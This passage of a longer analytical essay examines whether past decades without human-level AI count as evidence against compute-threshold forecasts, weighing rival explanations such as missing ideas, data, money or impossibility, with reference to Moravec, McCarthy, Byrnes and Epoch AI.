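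Data over a longer period also count against the idea that the best-equipped AI researchers' computing power stood still. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of milestone systems and finds that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. Over thirty years that is a factor of about 100,000, which is the growth that Moravec reported for computers in general but said AI had not had. The estimate rests on only 19 systems in 58 years, and milestones are by definition not typical. Total operations can also grow because people run their programs for longer. Still, it is hard to see how training compute could have grown that much if the best-equipped researchers had been stuck at 1 MIPS.

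Both of Hanson's quantities matter for a fair test. The speed of the fastest machine researchers had determines whether anyone could have succeeded, and the number of people with such machines determines how many tries there were. But correcting Moravec's history does not make the 1980s a test of his threshold, because even the IBM machine peaked at only 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s, about ten thousand times too slow.

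### When a fast machine is slow

In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer of the Connection Machine, trying to run a program on it that turned a robot's sensor readings into a map. The model he used, the CM-2, had 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. His program had to keep lining up two separate grids, and the processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, even after trying half a dozen approaches. The workstation on his desk did 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have given him the same power with much less trouble. He reported that others had the same experience, and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

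The same kind of machine worked well for neural networks, so whether researchers effectively had a fast computer in 1990 depended on what they wanted to run. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, McKenna and colleagues (1989) trained networks at about 180 million connections per second on a full-size version with some 65,000 processors. If speed is proportional to the number of processors, a machine of the size Moravec used would have managed about 11 million connections per second. That is over two hundred times the Vax-class figure for NETtalk and perhaps ten times what his workstation could have done.

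Deep Blue is a more extreme case. It ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS on chess but only about a thousand on anything else. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 discussion, guessed that reprogrammable chips with Deep Blue's chess power could be added to a desktop computer for less than $6,000, and so the hardware for human-level AI might already exist. But a chip that evaluates chess positions quickly may not help with another task, and the machine shouldn't count until somebody has measured its speed on that task.

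Hooker thinks a mismatch of this kind held back neural networks for decades. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and the type of network that later transformed image recognition. Training requires huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time, but ordinary processors work through instructions in sequence and fetch data through one narrow channel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

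Hooker lists the Connection Machine among computers built for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks, but measurements from 1988 and 1989 show that it ran them well. Such machines were, however, scarce and awkward to use. When Witbrock and Zagha took their measurements, only 356 of the IBM machine's 566 processors were working. Their method also gave up some learning for speed, because the processors pooled their corrections before changing the network. A program that corrected the network after every example could learn NETtalk in ten passes through the data, and Witbrock and Zagha doubted that ten pooled corrections could match that.

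An attempt can also fail for the opposite reason, because it has the hardware but no method that can use it. From 1983 to 1993 the US military's research agency, DARPA, spent about a billion dollars on a programme called Strategic Computing. It relied heavily on expert systems, programs that reason from rules people write by hand. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, describes the plan to go from 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. The fast hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up. An early medical system, MYCIN, had taken twenty person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate 30,000 rules would take over 1,200 person-years, and faster chips would not reduce the time people needed to write them.

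Expert opinion at the time is a poor guide to which methods can benefit from more compute. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. OpenAI later used it to train GPT-3. Measurements, such as whether the error rate kept falling in larger runs, are therefore a better way to judge the third condition. If nobody did larger runs, nobody knows whether the method would have benefited from more compute, and the decade was at best a partial test.

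### Fewer researchers with bigger machines

Moravec rejected the idea that funders should fire most researchers. He agreed that giving everyone's equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each of them a hundred times more powerful, which he counted as a lead of about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the remaining 1% would still each have had ten times as much as before, so by Moravec's logic progress would still have sped up. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear in an extreme case, such as "100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, exactly his estimate for the brain. So he did not expect researchers to succeed as soon as they had enough compute, and their failure would mean little until they had worked with it for a while.

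A few days later Moravec worked the idea into a model. It assumes that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation, which runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. The price of compute halves every year, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, which is a million times the speed of the first workstation, or about twenty doublings. When the funders fire researchers, those who remain share the computer budget of those who left. The first three columns of the table give Moravec's scenarios.

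| Researchers | Compute for each | Year of AI in Moravec's model | Researcher-years by then | Year of AI if discoveries take trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 | 21 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 | 24 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 140 | 28 |

In Moravec's model, the first scenario costs $200 million a year but the last costs only $101 million, because he reallocates the computers without spending the money saved on salaries. Spending it on more compute would bring the later dates forward by a year at most, so the difference in budget hardly matters.

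The more serious gap is that Moravec's dates leave out the work needed to make the discoveries. They hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time, and in the last scenario ten people have to do in 140 researcher-years what a thousand did in 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because he thought of AI research as repeating the trial and error of evolution, in which much depends on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

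Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. It still needed the number of trials that AI requires, the cost of each trial, and a production function, which is an economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The inputs here would be researchers and MIPS, and the output would be successful trials. He also pointed out that if adding researchers never makes each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research, wait, and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

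The last column of the table shows that adding a production function can reverse Moravec's result, so that firing researchers delays AI. It uses Tadepalli's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and assumes that AI takes as many discoveries as 1,000 researchers would make in twenty years. Total compute is the same in all four scenarios, so only the number of researchers matters. Ten researchers make discoveries at 0.01^0.55, or 8%, of the rate of a thousand. The rate grows by a factor of 2^0.45, about 1.37, each year as compute gets cheaper, but the ten still don't make enough discoveries until year 28. Nobody knows whether a formula fitted to one company in the 2020s would have held in 1998, but the example shows that Moravec's conclusion depends on the production function, which he left out.

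Economists have since tried to supply that part. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats computers as capital and AI researchers as labour, and it uses the same type of formula as Tadepalli, which assumes a moderate degree of substitution between the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead tried to measure that degree, using a formula with an added quantity, σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for a shortage of researchers with more compute, or the reverse. When σ is zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding more of the other doesn't help.

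They estimated σ from how four companies changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute got cheaper relative to salaries. Using raw compute, they got 2.58. But models were growing over that period, so near-full-size experiments needed more and more compute. When they adjusted for this, their estimate was –0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

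The two estimates imply very different results for Moravec's ten researchers. If both inputs have equal weight in the formula, cutting staff by 99% while keeping total compute the same lowers output by about two thirds under the first estimate and by 99% under the second. The data cannot settle which is right, so Hanson's production function is still largely unknown. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest the opposite, that final training runs take the smaller share.

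By 2026, compute and research labour were also no longer separate inputs, because AI systems supplied some of the labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models that contribution as C^γ × K, where C is how capable the systems are, K is the compute spent on running them, and γ is how much capability counts relative to quantity. In this model, a laboratory that is short of compute also has less AI research labour.

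### Why nobody paid for a proof

David Villa, another participant in the 1998 discussion, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Physicists spent far more on testing competing theories of particles. And if a $20 million machine came close to human level, a $30 or $40 million one might go beyond it.

Moravec answered that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions, because the buyer of such a computer must also pay to keep it busy. Nobody in power saw enough need for it or thought success likely enough. He compared AI to atomic physics, which was an oddball interest with little support until the atomic bomb. In the 1960s governments had paid generously for automatic translation and for computers to manage a nuclear war, but the hardware was so inadequate that money could not make up for it. Compute was also getting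 cheaper so fast that he was content to work towards AI around 2020 instead of campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

This last reason makes it harder to learn from failure. If the price of compute halves every year, a budget a hundred times larger gives a lead of less than seven years, so sensible people wait. There will then tend to be few or no attempts in the first years after a threshold becomes affordable, and those years should not count as years of failure. Waiting is much harder to justify when prices fall more slowly. At the rate AI Impacts found in 2017, a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years, the same budget gives a lead of 20 to 32 years.

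Most of what AI companies spend on compute today goes to research and development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Moravec foresaw something like this when he expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

### The danger of endless excuses

Anyone who believes that compute is what matters can explain away any failure by saying that the machines were in the wrong hands, were of the wrong kind, or arrived too recently. *ARPA and SCI* warns of a similar danger in research funding, where money can keep flowing to technologies that are always just on the horizon because high-risk research often doesn't work out. Hooker's idea can be misused in the same way, since supporters of any failed method can blame the hardware and, as Hooker admits, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different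 machines.

Some excuses for failure are true, and the way to test them is to supply what was supposedly missing. Supporters of neural networks blamed the hardware, and the same methods began to work when graphics chips became available. Strategic Computing's planners thought that a lack of computing power had hampered expert systems, but the systems still failed once the power was available. An excuse deserves more credit the more clearly we can predict from it what will happen when the missing resource is supplied.

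Defenders and critics of compute therefore need to agree on several things before they look at the results. They need to set the threshold, specify which kind of compute it refers to, and decide whose machines count. They should use speeds measured on the relevant programs, not advertised peaks. They need numbers for the fourth and fifth conditions, such as "five groups, each able to run a hundred full-size experiments, for ten years". They also need to agree that the list of conditions is complete, so that nobody can add a seventh after the failure. And they should name some result short of human-level AI that ought to appear along the way, because otherwise the defenders' claim can't be tested until the very end.

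Moravec made some predictions that could be checked long before anyone had a computer as powerful as a brain. He forecast robots with the movement and perception of a lizard by 2010, but this is hard to test because people can disagree about what a lizard can do. His scale for robot vision is more specific. He estimated that 100 MIPS is enough to follow a road, 1,000 to perceive a space roughly in three dimensions, and 10,000 to find objects in clutter. If researchers had run vision programs at 10,000 MIPS for ten years without finding objects in clutter, he would have been wrong by his own standard.

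For past decades, the nearest substitute for an agreement is what people wrote beforehand. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to match his lower estimate of the brain's computing power by 2008 at the latest. He allowed another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, so anyone who used his figures could blame failures on lack of access only until 2018.

### A checklist

Multiplying the chances that each condition held, given that the ones before it did, gives a rough probability that they all held. Each chance depends on the earlier conditions to avoid double counting, because a group rich enough to own a fast machine can probably also afford many experiments on it. The table does this for two periods, each with its own threshold for enough computing speed. One threshold follows McCarthy's view that computers of the early 1970s were fast enough. The other assumes that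 10^9 operations per second is enough, which is roughly the speed that Strategic Computing promised for 1992. The numbers are judgements, and a reasonable person could double or halve several of them.

| Condition | 1970s, if 10^6 is enough | 1986–1995, if 10^9 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers had the machines | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The machines suited the work | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Someone tried methods able to use the compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
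| There was compute for many experiments | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Enough years passed | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Chance of a fair test** | **16%** | **1%** |
| The needed data were at hand | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Chance of a fair test of the algorithms alone** | **5%** | **0.3%** |

In the 1970s the major laboratories all had machines of about the required speed, but these had little memory and were shared among many users. The biggest doubt is whether anyone was still aiming at human-level AI. In the second period a few researchers had machines that were fast enough, but these were experimental and time on them was scarce.

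Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions tends to make the answer too low. Six conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding give only 53% together, and splitting them into twelve conditions at 90% each lowers that to 28%. This is another reason to fix the list in advance and to compare the product with a direct guess about the whole decade. It also helps to check which number affects the result most. If one is sure that people in the 1970s were seriously trying, the third entry rises from 0.5 to 1 and the chance of a fair test doubles to 32%. If the chance of a fair test was 16%, even someone convinced that compute was all that mattered should have seen at least a five-in-six chance that the decade would end without human-level AI.

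## Listing the rival obstacles and what each predicts

If a decade was a fair test and still ended without human-level AI, that counts against the view that compute, at the claimed threshold, was the only thing missing. Which other explanation gains support depends on which obstacles are considered and what each would have predicted. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, the pseudonymous blogger lsusr (2021) listed four possible obstacles: too little training data, too little hardware, core algorithms too complicated for people to code, and missing theoretical insights. lsusr dismissed all but the last.

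An argument by elimination works only if its list of explanations is complete and every dismissal is sound. lsusr's list omits a lack of effort or money, and lsusr rules out impossibility by appealing to the laws of physics. A fuller list has five explanations. Human-level AI may need more compute than people estimated. Researchers may have lacked ideas, including both theory and workable code. They may have lacked data or knowledge. Too few researchers may have tried, or they may have had too little money. Or digital computers may be incapable of human-level AI.

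### More compute than estimated

Some programs already get the right answer but are too slow. Moravec estimated that finding objects in clutter requires 10,000 MIPS, partly because programs had done it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work would take about 3.6 seconds. This is nearly ideal evidence that speed is the obstacle, because the method already works.

Moravec also thought that faster machines changed which methods were worth using. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were hand-crafted for efficiency. By the late 1980s, 10 MIPS computers could read most printed text using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, because they could weigh more possibilities than a programmer could tune.

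*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that this pattern holds across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and then stops helping, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because their computing power stays roughly fixed during a single project, so they don't plan for how much it grows over a decade.

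Sutton's examples are weaker evidence than they look that only compute was missing. In each, someone also had to find a method that could use the compute, such as learning by self-play in Go. The essay better supports a view about which ideas matter than the view that no ideas were missing. It also describes only successes, so it doesn't show how often a general method got far more compute and still failed.

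The threshold may be too low. In the 1998 exchange that Hanson opened, Sandberg estimated the brain's computing power from cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that seem to act as units. The brain has about 10^8 columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second per link, the total is 10^16 signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec objected that counting signals measures how busy the brain is and is a poor guide to how much useful computation it does. But if Sandberg was right, and computing prices fall tenfold every four years, then hardware was still insufficient for the first eight years of a decade that began at Moravec's threshold.

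If compute is the obstacle, a fixed method should keep improving as people give it more compute. lsusr dismissed hardware by predicting that existing algorithms would not reach human level on any amount of extra hardware, but gave no argument for this. The prediction is testable, but using it as a premise assumes most of what lsusr wanted to show. A commenter replied that either more hardware or better algorithms would probably be enough on its own, and suggested scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold. In training compute, that is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training runs exceeded this, but their developers had also changed the methods and data, so the runs don't settle who was right.

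### Missing ideas

Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come.

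McCarthy's best argument came from the history of logic. In an interview in *AI will be simple*, he pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Boole found it 150 years later but missed predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". None of these steps needed a machine, so an idea about thinking can go undiscovered for a century even when nothing else is lacking. This history doesn't show whether AI depends on ideas of that kind.

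McCarthy also took it as proof that programmers do not understand a task if people outperform computers at it, or if computers need a great deal of computation to keep up. This rule is too generous because it counts both failure and success by brute force as evidence of missing ideas. His specific diagnoses are more useful because they could turn out wrong. In 2007, when Go programs were still very weak, he thought they needed a way to divide a position into parts, analyse each one, and then work out how the parts interact. The programs that eventually succeeded used search and learning by self-play, and nobody had to write in that mechanism. Go programs had therefore been missing an idea, but it was not the one McCarthy proposed, and it needed a lot of compute.

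The clearest sign of a missing idea is a new method that lets old machines do the task. McCarthy expected that better understanding would produce strong chess programs that do far less computation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives an example that partly fits. A neural network can probably play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the perhaps one billion synapses in a honeybee's brain. But the network got its skill from training, so its makers did not have to understand chess any better than before.

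Byrnes makes the same kind of claim about intelligence in general. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. Starting from Carlsmith's method, he estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses per second and allows one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He expects an AI to need perhaps a hundred times less than that, because a programmer who understands what neurons compute does not have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory.

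The hundredfold saving is a guess, as Byrnes admits. The 75% also assumes that somebody already knows how to build the AI and has spent a few years making it efficient, so it describes how little hardware would be necessary after the ideas are known. The obstacle can also depend on the goal. Byrnes sets a demanding one, an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann. He is confident that this requires important new ideas, but less confident about easier tests of human-level AI, which a huge version of current language models might pass by brute force.

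Yudkowsky went much further in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He thought that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982, and that humans might manage to fit it onto a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. The second claim is about what humans might achieve in a hundred to a thousand years. If ideas arrive that slowly, we should expect ten years of failure even on sufficient hardware, and that failure is weak evidence about whether the ideas exist.

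Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, thought that researchers lacked a way to combine methods they already had. His lecture slides, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (Minsky, 2008), date the problem to about 1980, when most researchers each settled on a single approach. He argued that rule-based systems did not scale up, formal logic was too rigid for analogies, and neural networks did not support reflection, whereas people switch to another way of thinking when one fails. His evidence was that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Seven years later ResNet-152, a neural network, could recognise objects in photographs without any of the mechanisms he had called for. This shows how risky it is to infer a particular missing idea from a particular failure, though it does not refute his view of reflection.

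The physicist David Deutsch has the most radical version of this view. In an essay excerpted by the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the search for artificial general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that hardware is no barrier in principle, because a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks people don't yet understand how minds create new explanations. Programmers usually define a testable objective and train a program to meet it. Deutsch thinks they will have to give this up, because nobody can specify what a good explanation will look like before someone has thought of it.

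Deutsch also argued that the missing idea must be small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasoned that the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the essay, pointed out that if intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the difference in DNA contains only the fourth, but a programmer still has to supply all four. Another commenter said that creativity is just search and the rest is engineering. Someone replied that this is like saying dark matter is just physics, which is true but doesn't help anyone find it.

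Deutsch's view predicts that programs trained to meet a testable objective will never produce new explanations, however much compute people use. This prediction has the merit of being sharp, since one clear counterexample would refute it.

### Missing data or knowledge

Hanson remarked that many researchers had avoided the fields Moravec cited. Those fields were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, and researchers avoided them because computing power seemed to be the limit there. Moravec's sample may therefore show only that progress follows hardware in fields where hardware is the obstacle. Moravec also said that human intelligence needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked whether programs would acquire it any faster as computers improved. Moravec partly conceded the point, saying that larger systems would need far more data gathering than anyone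 had yet attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would do it.

The most determined attempt to supply knowledge directly was Cyc, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat's team wrote by hand. It contains facts of the kind Minsky liked to list, such as that you can pull with a string but not push with it. McCarthy called the collection "large but spotty". In a post to an online discussion group, Minsky (2003) wrote that Lenat was the only major researcher to have worked intensely on the problem, and that Cyc still contained far less knowledge than a child of two or three has.

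Minsky thought each of us knows millions of such things. At the rate people wrote MYCIN's rules, writing a million would take about 42,000 person-years. Common-sense facts are easier to write than medical rules, but the calculation shows why most researchers wanted machines to learn them instead. Minsky called such learners "baby machines" and thought they had failed because they started with poor ways of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat", he wrote. On this account, machines lacked knowledge because of a missing idea about how they should learn.

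Once programs could learn from text, the case for data grew much stronger. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

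GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text. The factors are guesses Byrnes chose to test whether his account was plausible, so the 8 is not a measurement. Epoch AI also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Its newsletter on software progress cites the researcher Beren Millidge and the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on data.

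This evidence bears on lsusr's argument that data is not the obstacle because the internet holds more of it than a person's genes and life experience combined. The claim about quantity is probably right. Byrnes estimates that a brain learns at most 12 gigabytes, and Moravec put the human genome at a few billion bits, less than one gigabyte. But this shows only that there is enough data for a program that learns as efficiently as a person. A program that learns less from each example needs more examples. The data also have to be of the right kind. A child learns by pushing things over, and web pages contain little of that experience. Which web pages a program is trained on also seems to matter a good deal, as nanochat suggests. Finally, the argument relies on the size of the internet in 2021, so it does not apply to 1985.

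Data would be the obstacle if a new dataset made old methods work on machines people already had. But AI systems now produce some of the data, which complicates this test. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3% as much training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so an apparent improvement in data can depend on compute that someone else has already used.

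### Missing effort or money

By the end of the 1970s, Moravec had given up hope of an Apollo project for AI. He still thought that an effort like the one in the weapons laboratories would produce a computer as powerful as a brain in about twenty years. He then estimated the brain's power at 10^12 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputers had reached that speed by 1998. His hardware forecast was good, but other people got the machines, and the effort he had imagined for AI never took place.

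Effort can also go to the wrong things. McCarthy thought that once companies were competing to win at computer chess, it had become something like genetics if the founders of that science had spent their time breeding faster fruit flies for races. Minsky blamed incentives. He said a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for finding what is wrong with a theory, whereas an AI researcher hides a program's limitations to keep investors. McCarthy said that "both racers seem to be walking" in the race between the two main lines of research, imitating people and formalising common sense.

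In *HAL Isn't Here?* (1997), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram wrote that he thought the absence of thinking machines was "basically just an accident" and could have gone either way. He rejected the usual explanation that technology had progressed too slowly. If he was right, a few more serious attempts might have been enough to build one.

The best evidence that money was missing would be cases where adding people was enough to make known methods succeed on existing machines. Such cases are hard to find because money rarely buys only people. Chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering were well funded and ahead of the rest of AI in the 1990s, but their money had also bought them access to the largest computers. Strategic Computing is evidence against this explanation, at least for expert systems, because a billion dollars did not make them scale up. Unlike the other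 candidates, money can pay for compute, data and the people who have ideas, so even if a project did lack money, that does not show which of these it needed to buy.

### Impossibility on digital computers

Some people conclude from the long failure that AI cannot be done. McCarthy lists them alongside philosophers who had independent arguments, which differ in what they predict. John Searle holds that the idea of a non-biological intelligent machine is incoherent, but his argument allows that a program might behave exactly as an intelligent person would. It is therefore compatible with human-level AI, defined by the tasks it can do, and the failure to build such AI is not evidence for his view.

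The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians do something no computer can. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that for some kinds of mathematical problem no algorithm is guaranteed to find the answer. One such problem is whether a polynomial equation in several variables has a solution in whole numbers. Penrose bases his conclusion on the fact that mathematicians solve many of these equations. McCarthy replied that people cannot guarantee an answer to every such equation either. The theorems rule out a method that always works, but neither people nor programs need one to be good at mathematics.

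Penrose also thinks that explaining consciousness will take new physics. A commenter on lsusr's post answered that brains consist of protons, neutrons, electrons and photons, which physicists already know how to model under the conditions found on Earth. Deutsch's argument from universality supports this reply. If the brain is a physical system that a computer can simulate, the only remaining limits are speed and memory. Human-level AI might still be out of reach in practice if the simulation needed more compute than anyone could ever build, which would be an extreme case of needing more compute than estimated.

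Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, attacked the intuition behind many of these arguments. He observed that we are so impressed by genius that we forget how little we know about ordinary thinking. He thought a genius has an unusual combination of common abilities and is not basically different from other people. Someone who says that computers lack the special ingredient of creativity should first be able to say what that ingredient is.

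The hypothesis that AI is impossible predicts certain failure in every decade. The other explanations predict failure almost as strongly for any decade in which the ingredient they identify was still missing. Another decade of failure therefore does little to favour impossibility over them. Stronger evidence for impossibility would be a particular ability that stayed out of reach while compute, methods and data all improved enormously.

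### What would tell them apart

| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute than estimated | A fixed method keeps improving with more compute, or gets right answers too slowly | The method stops improving well short of the goal |
| Missing ideas | A new method succeeds on old machines | Old methods succeed on bigger machines |
| Missing data or knowledge | A new dataset makes old methods work on old machines | Much more and better data makes little difference |
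| Missing effort or money | More people succeed with known methods and existing machines | A large, well-funded project fails with them |
| Impossibility | One ability stays out of reach whatever else improves | A program acquires that ability |

The table omits the fact that nobody has built human-level AI, because all five explanations predict it. The history of particular methods is more useful evidence, but it can also be ambiguous. When a method stops improving, it may have reached its own limit or run out of data, so a stall counts against compute as the obstacle without showing which rival explanation to prefer. Progress is just as hard to interpret when researchers get bigger machines, new methods and more data in the same few years, so experiments that change one thing at a time are much better evidence than history.

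### Why there may be no single obstacle

Suppose that human-level AI takes 10^28 FLOP of training with some reference method. One group has the reference method and 10^26 FLOP. Another has 10^28 FLOP and a method that is a hundred times less efficient. Effective compute is the product of training compute and the method's efficiency relative to the reference, so both groups have 10^26 FLOP of it and fall short by a factor of a hundred. Whether a group lacked compute or ideas depends on the choice of reference. Compared with the original reference, the first group lacked compute and the second lacked ideas. Compared with a method a hundred times more efficient, the first group had enough compute and lacked the idea.

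We can still ask which shortfall would have been easier to fix. If the price of compute falls tenfold every four years, getting a hundred times more compute takes either a hundred times the budget or an eight-year wait. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an idea that is a hundred times better, which may be one reason forecasters prefer to talk about compute.

The simple multiplication also assumes that a better method gives the same advantage at every scale, and some methods do not. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. With 10^15 FLOP of training the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 3 × 10^16 it was 26 times as efficient. The advantage grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold, which corresponds to

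advantage ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10^15)^0.42,

where C is the training compute in FLOP. On this trend, a group whose computer is a hundred times smaller loses more than a factor of a hundred. The Transformer's advantage also shrinks by a factor of 100^0.42, or about seven, so measured against the LSTM the group's effective compute is about 700 times smaller.

By the same formula, the Transformer's advantage disappears at about 10^13 FLOP, which would take a 1-MIPS computer nearly four months. If someone in the 1980s had tried the Transformer on the machines that most AI researchers had, it would probably have looked no better than the alternative. This claim rests on only two data points, and the experiments covered only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI is equally wary of extending the trend up to 10^23 FLOP, where the combined gain from the Transformer and later improvements would exceed 20,000-fold.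 But if the trend is even roughly right, "they lacked the idea" and "they lacked the compute" may both be incomplete explanations, because the idea or the compute alone would have achieved little.

Scale dependence also makes past algorithmic progress hard to measure. Byrnes imagines that researchers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger Transformers until 2025. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows each year as the models get larger, so a statistician who measures efficiency against the LSTM will report steady algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm hasn't changed since 2018. Yearly rates of algorithmic progress may therefore include gains that came from compute.

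Substitution can also fail in the other direction, when a method is so inefficient that no feasible amount of compute makes up for it. In chess, for example, a typical position has 30 or more legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs at least 30 times as much compute to look one move further, counting each player's turn as a move. Moravec reported that chess programs came to explore ten million times as many sequences between the 1950s and 1997. With exhaustive search, that increase would have let them look fewer than five moves further ahead. The actual gain was much larger because programmers found ways to skip unpromising lines.

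This helps reconcile two seemingly contradictory accounts of computer chess. Sutton says that massive search won, while Deutsch says that every improvement came from narrowing what the program examined. Both describe the same programs, in which clever pruning made extra compute useful.

In a more extreme case, a commenter in the forum discussion of Deutsch's essay proposed that a program could explain dark matter by generating hypotheses at random and checking them against the data. Another commenter compared this to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Such methods would work with unlimited compute, so in a sense the idea is not missing. But no real computer could finish the search, and a forecaster who treats compute and algorithms as freely interchangeable will overlook that limit.

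### Compute as a means of finding ideas

Ideas and compute are also connected because researchers use compute to look for ideas. In 1974, Moravec planned to link a million chips over ten years, and he expected the growing machine to serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". He was encouraged by how few trials evolution had needed to produce natural intelligence, which he estimated at no more than 10^18 survival experiments, including the failures.

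Language models provide a well-documented example. Until 2022, developers made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Fixing this balance, known as the Chinchilla correction after the model that demonstrated it, gave better results for the same compute. The correction needed no deep theory. Byrnes suggests it still took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many large runs with different settings. If he is right, the idea was missing because research compute was scarce.

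Small experiments can mislead as well. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can afford only small runs will keep some bad ideas and throw away some good ones. According to Epoch AI, training a model on people's ratings of its answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important with models the size of GPT-4.

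Byrnes expects the next major idea to lead to a kind of AI that needs very little compute to train, which would let people test and improve it quickly. Far more people experiment on small computers than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the idea first. If such an idea exists, researchers have for years had enough compute to find it, and they have failed for the reason McCarthy gave.

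Whether a missing idea counts as a shortage of compute also depends on the time span. A group that receives a thousand times more compute has no better ideas the next day, but it may have several after five years of experiments. The same group can therefore be held back by a lack of ideas over one year and by a lack of compute for finding them over ten.

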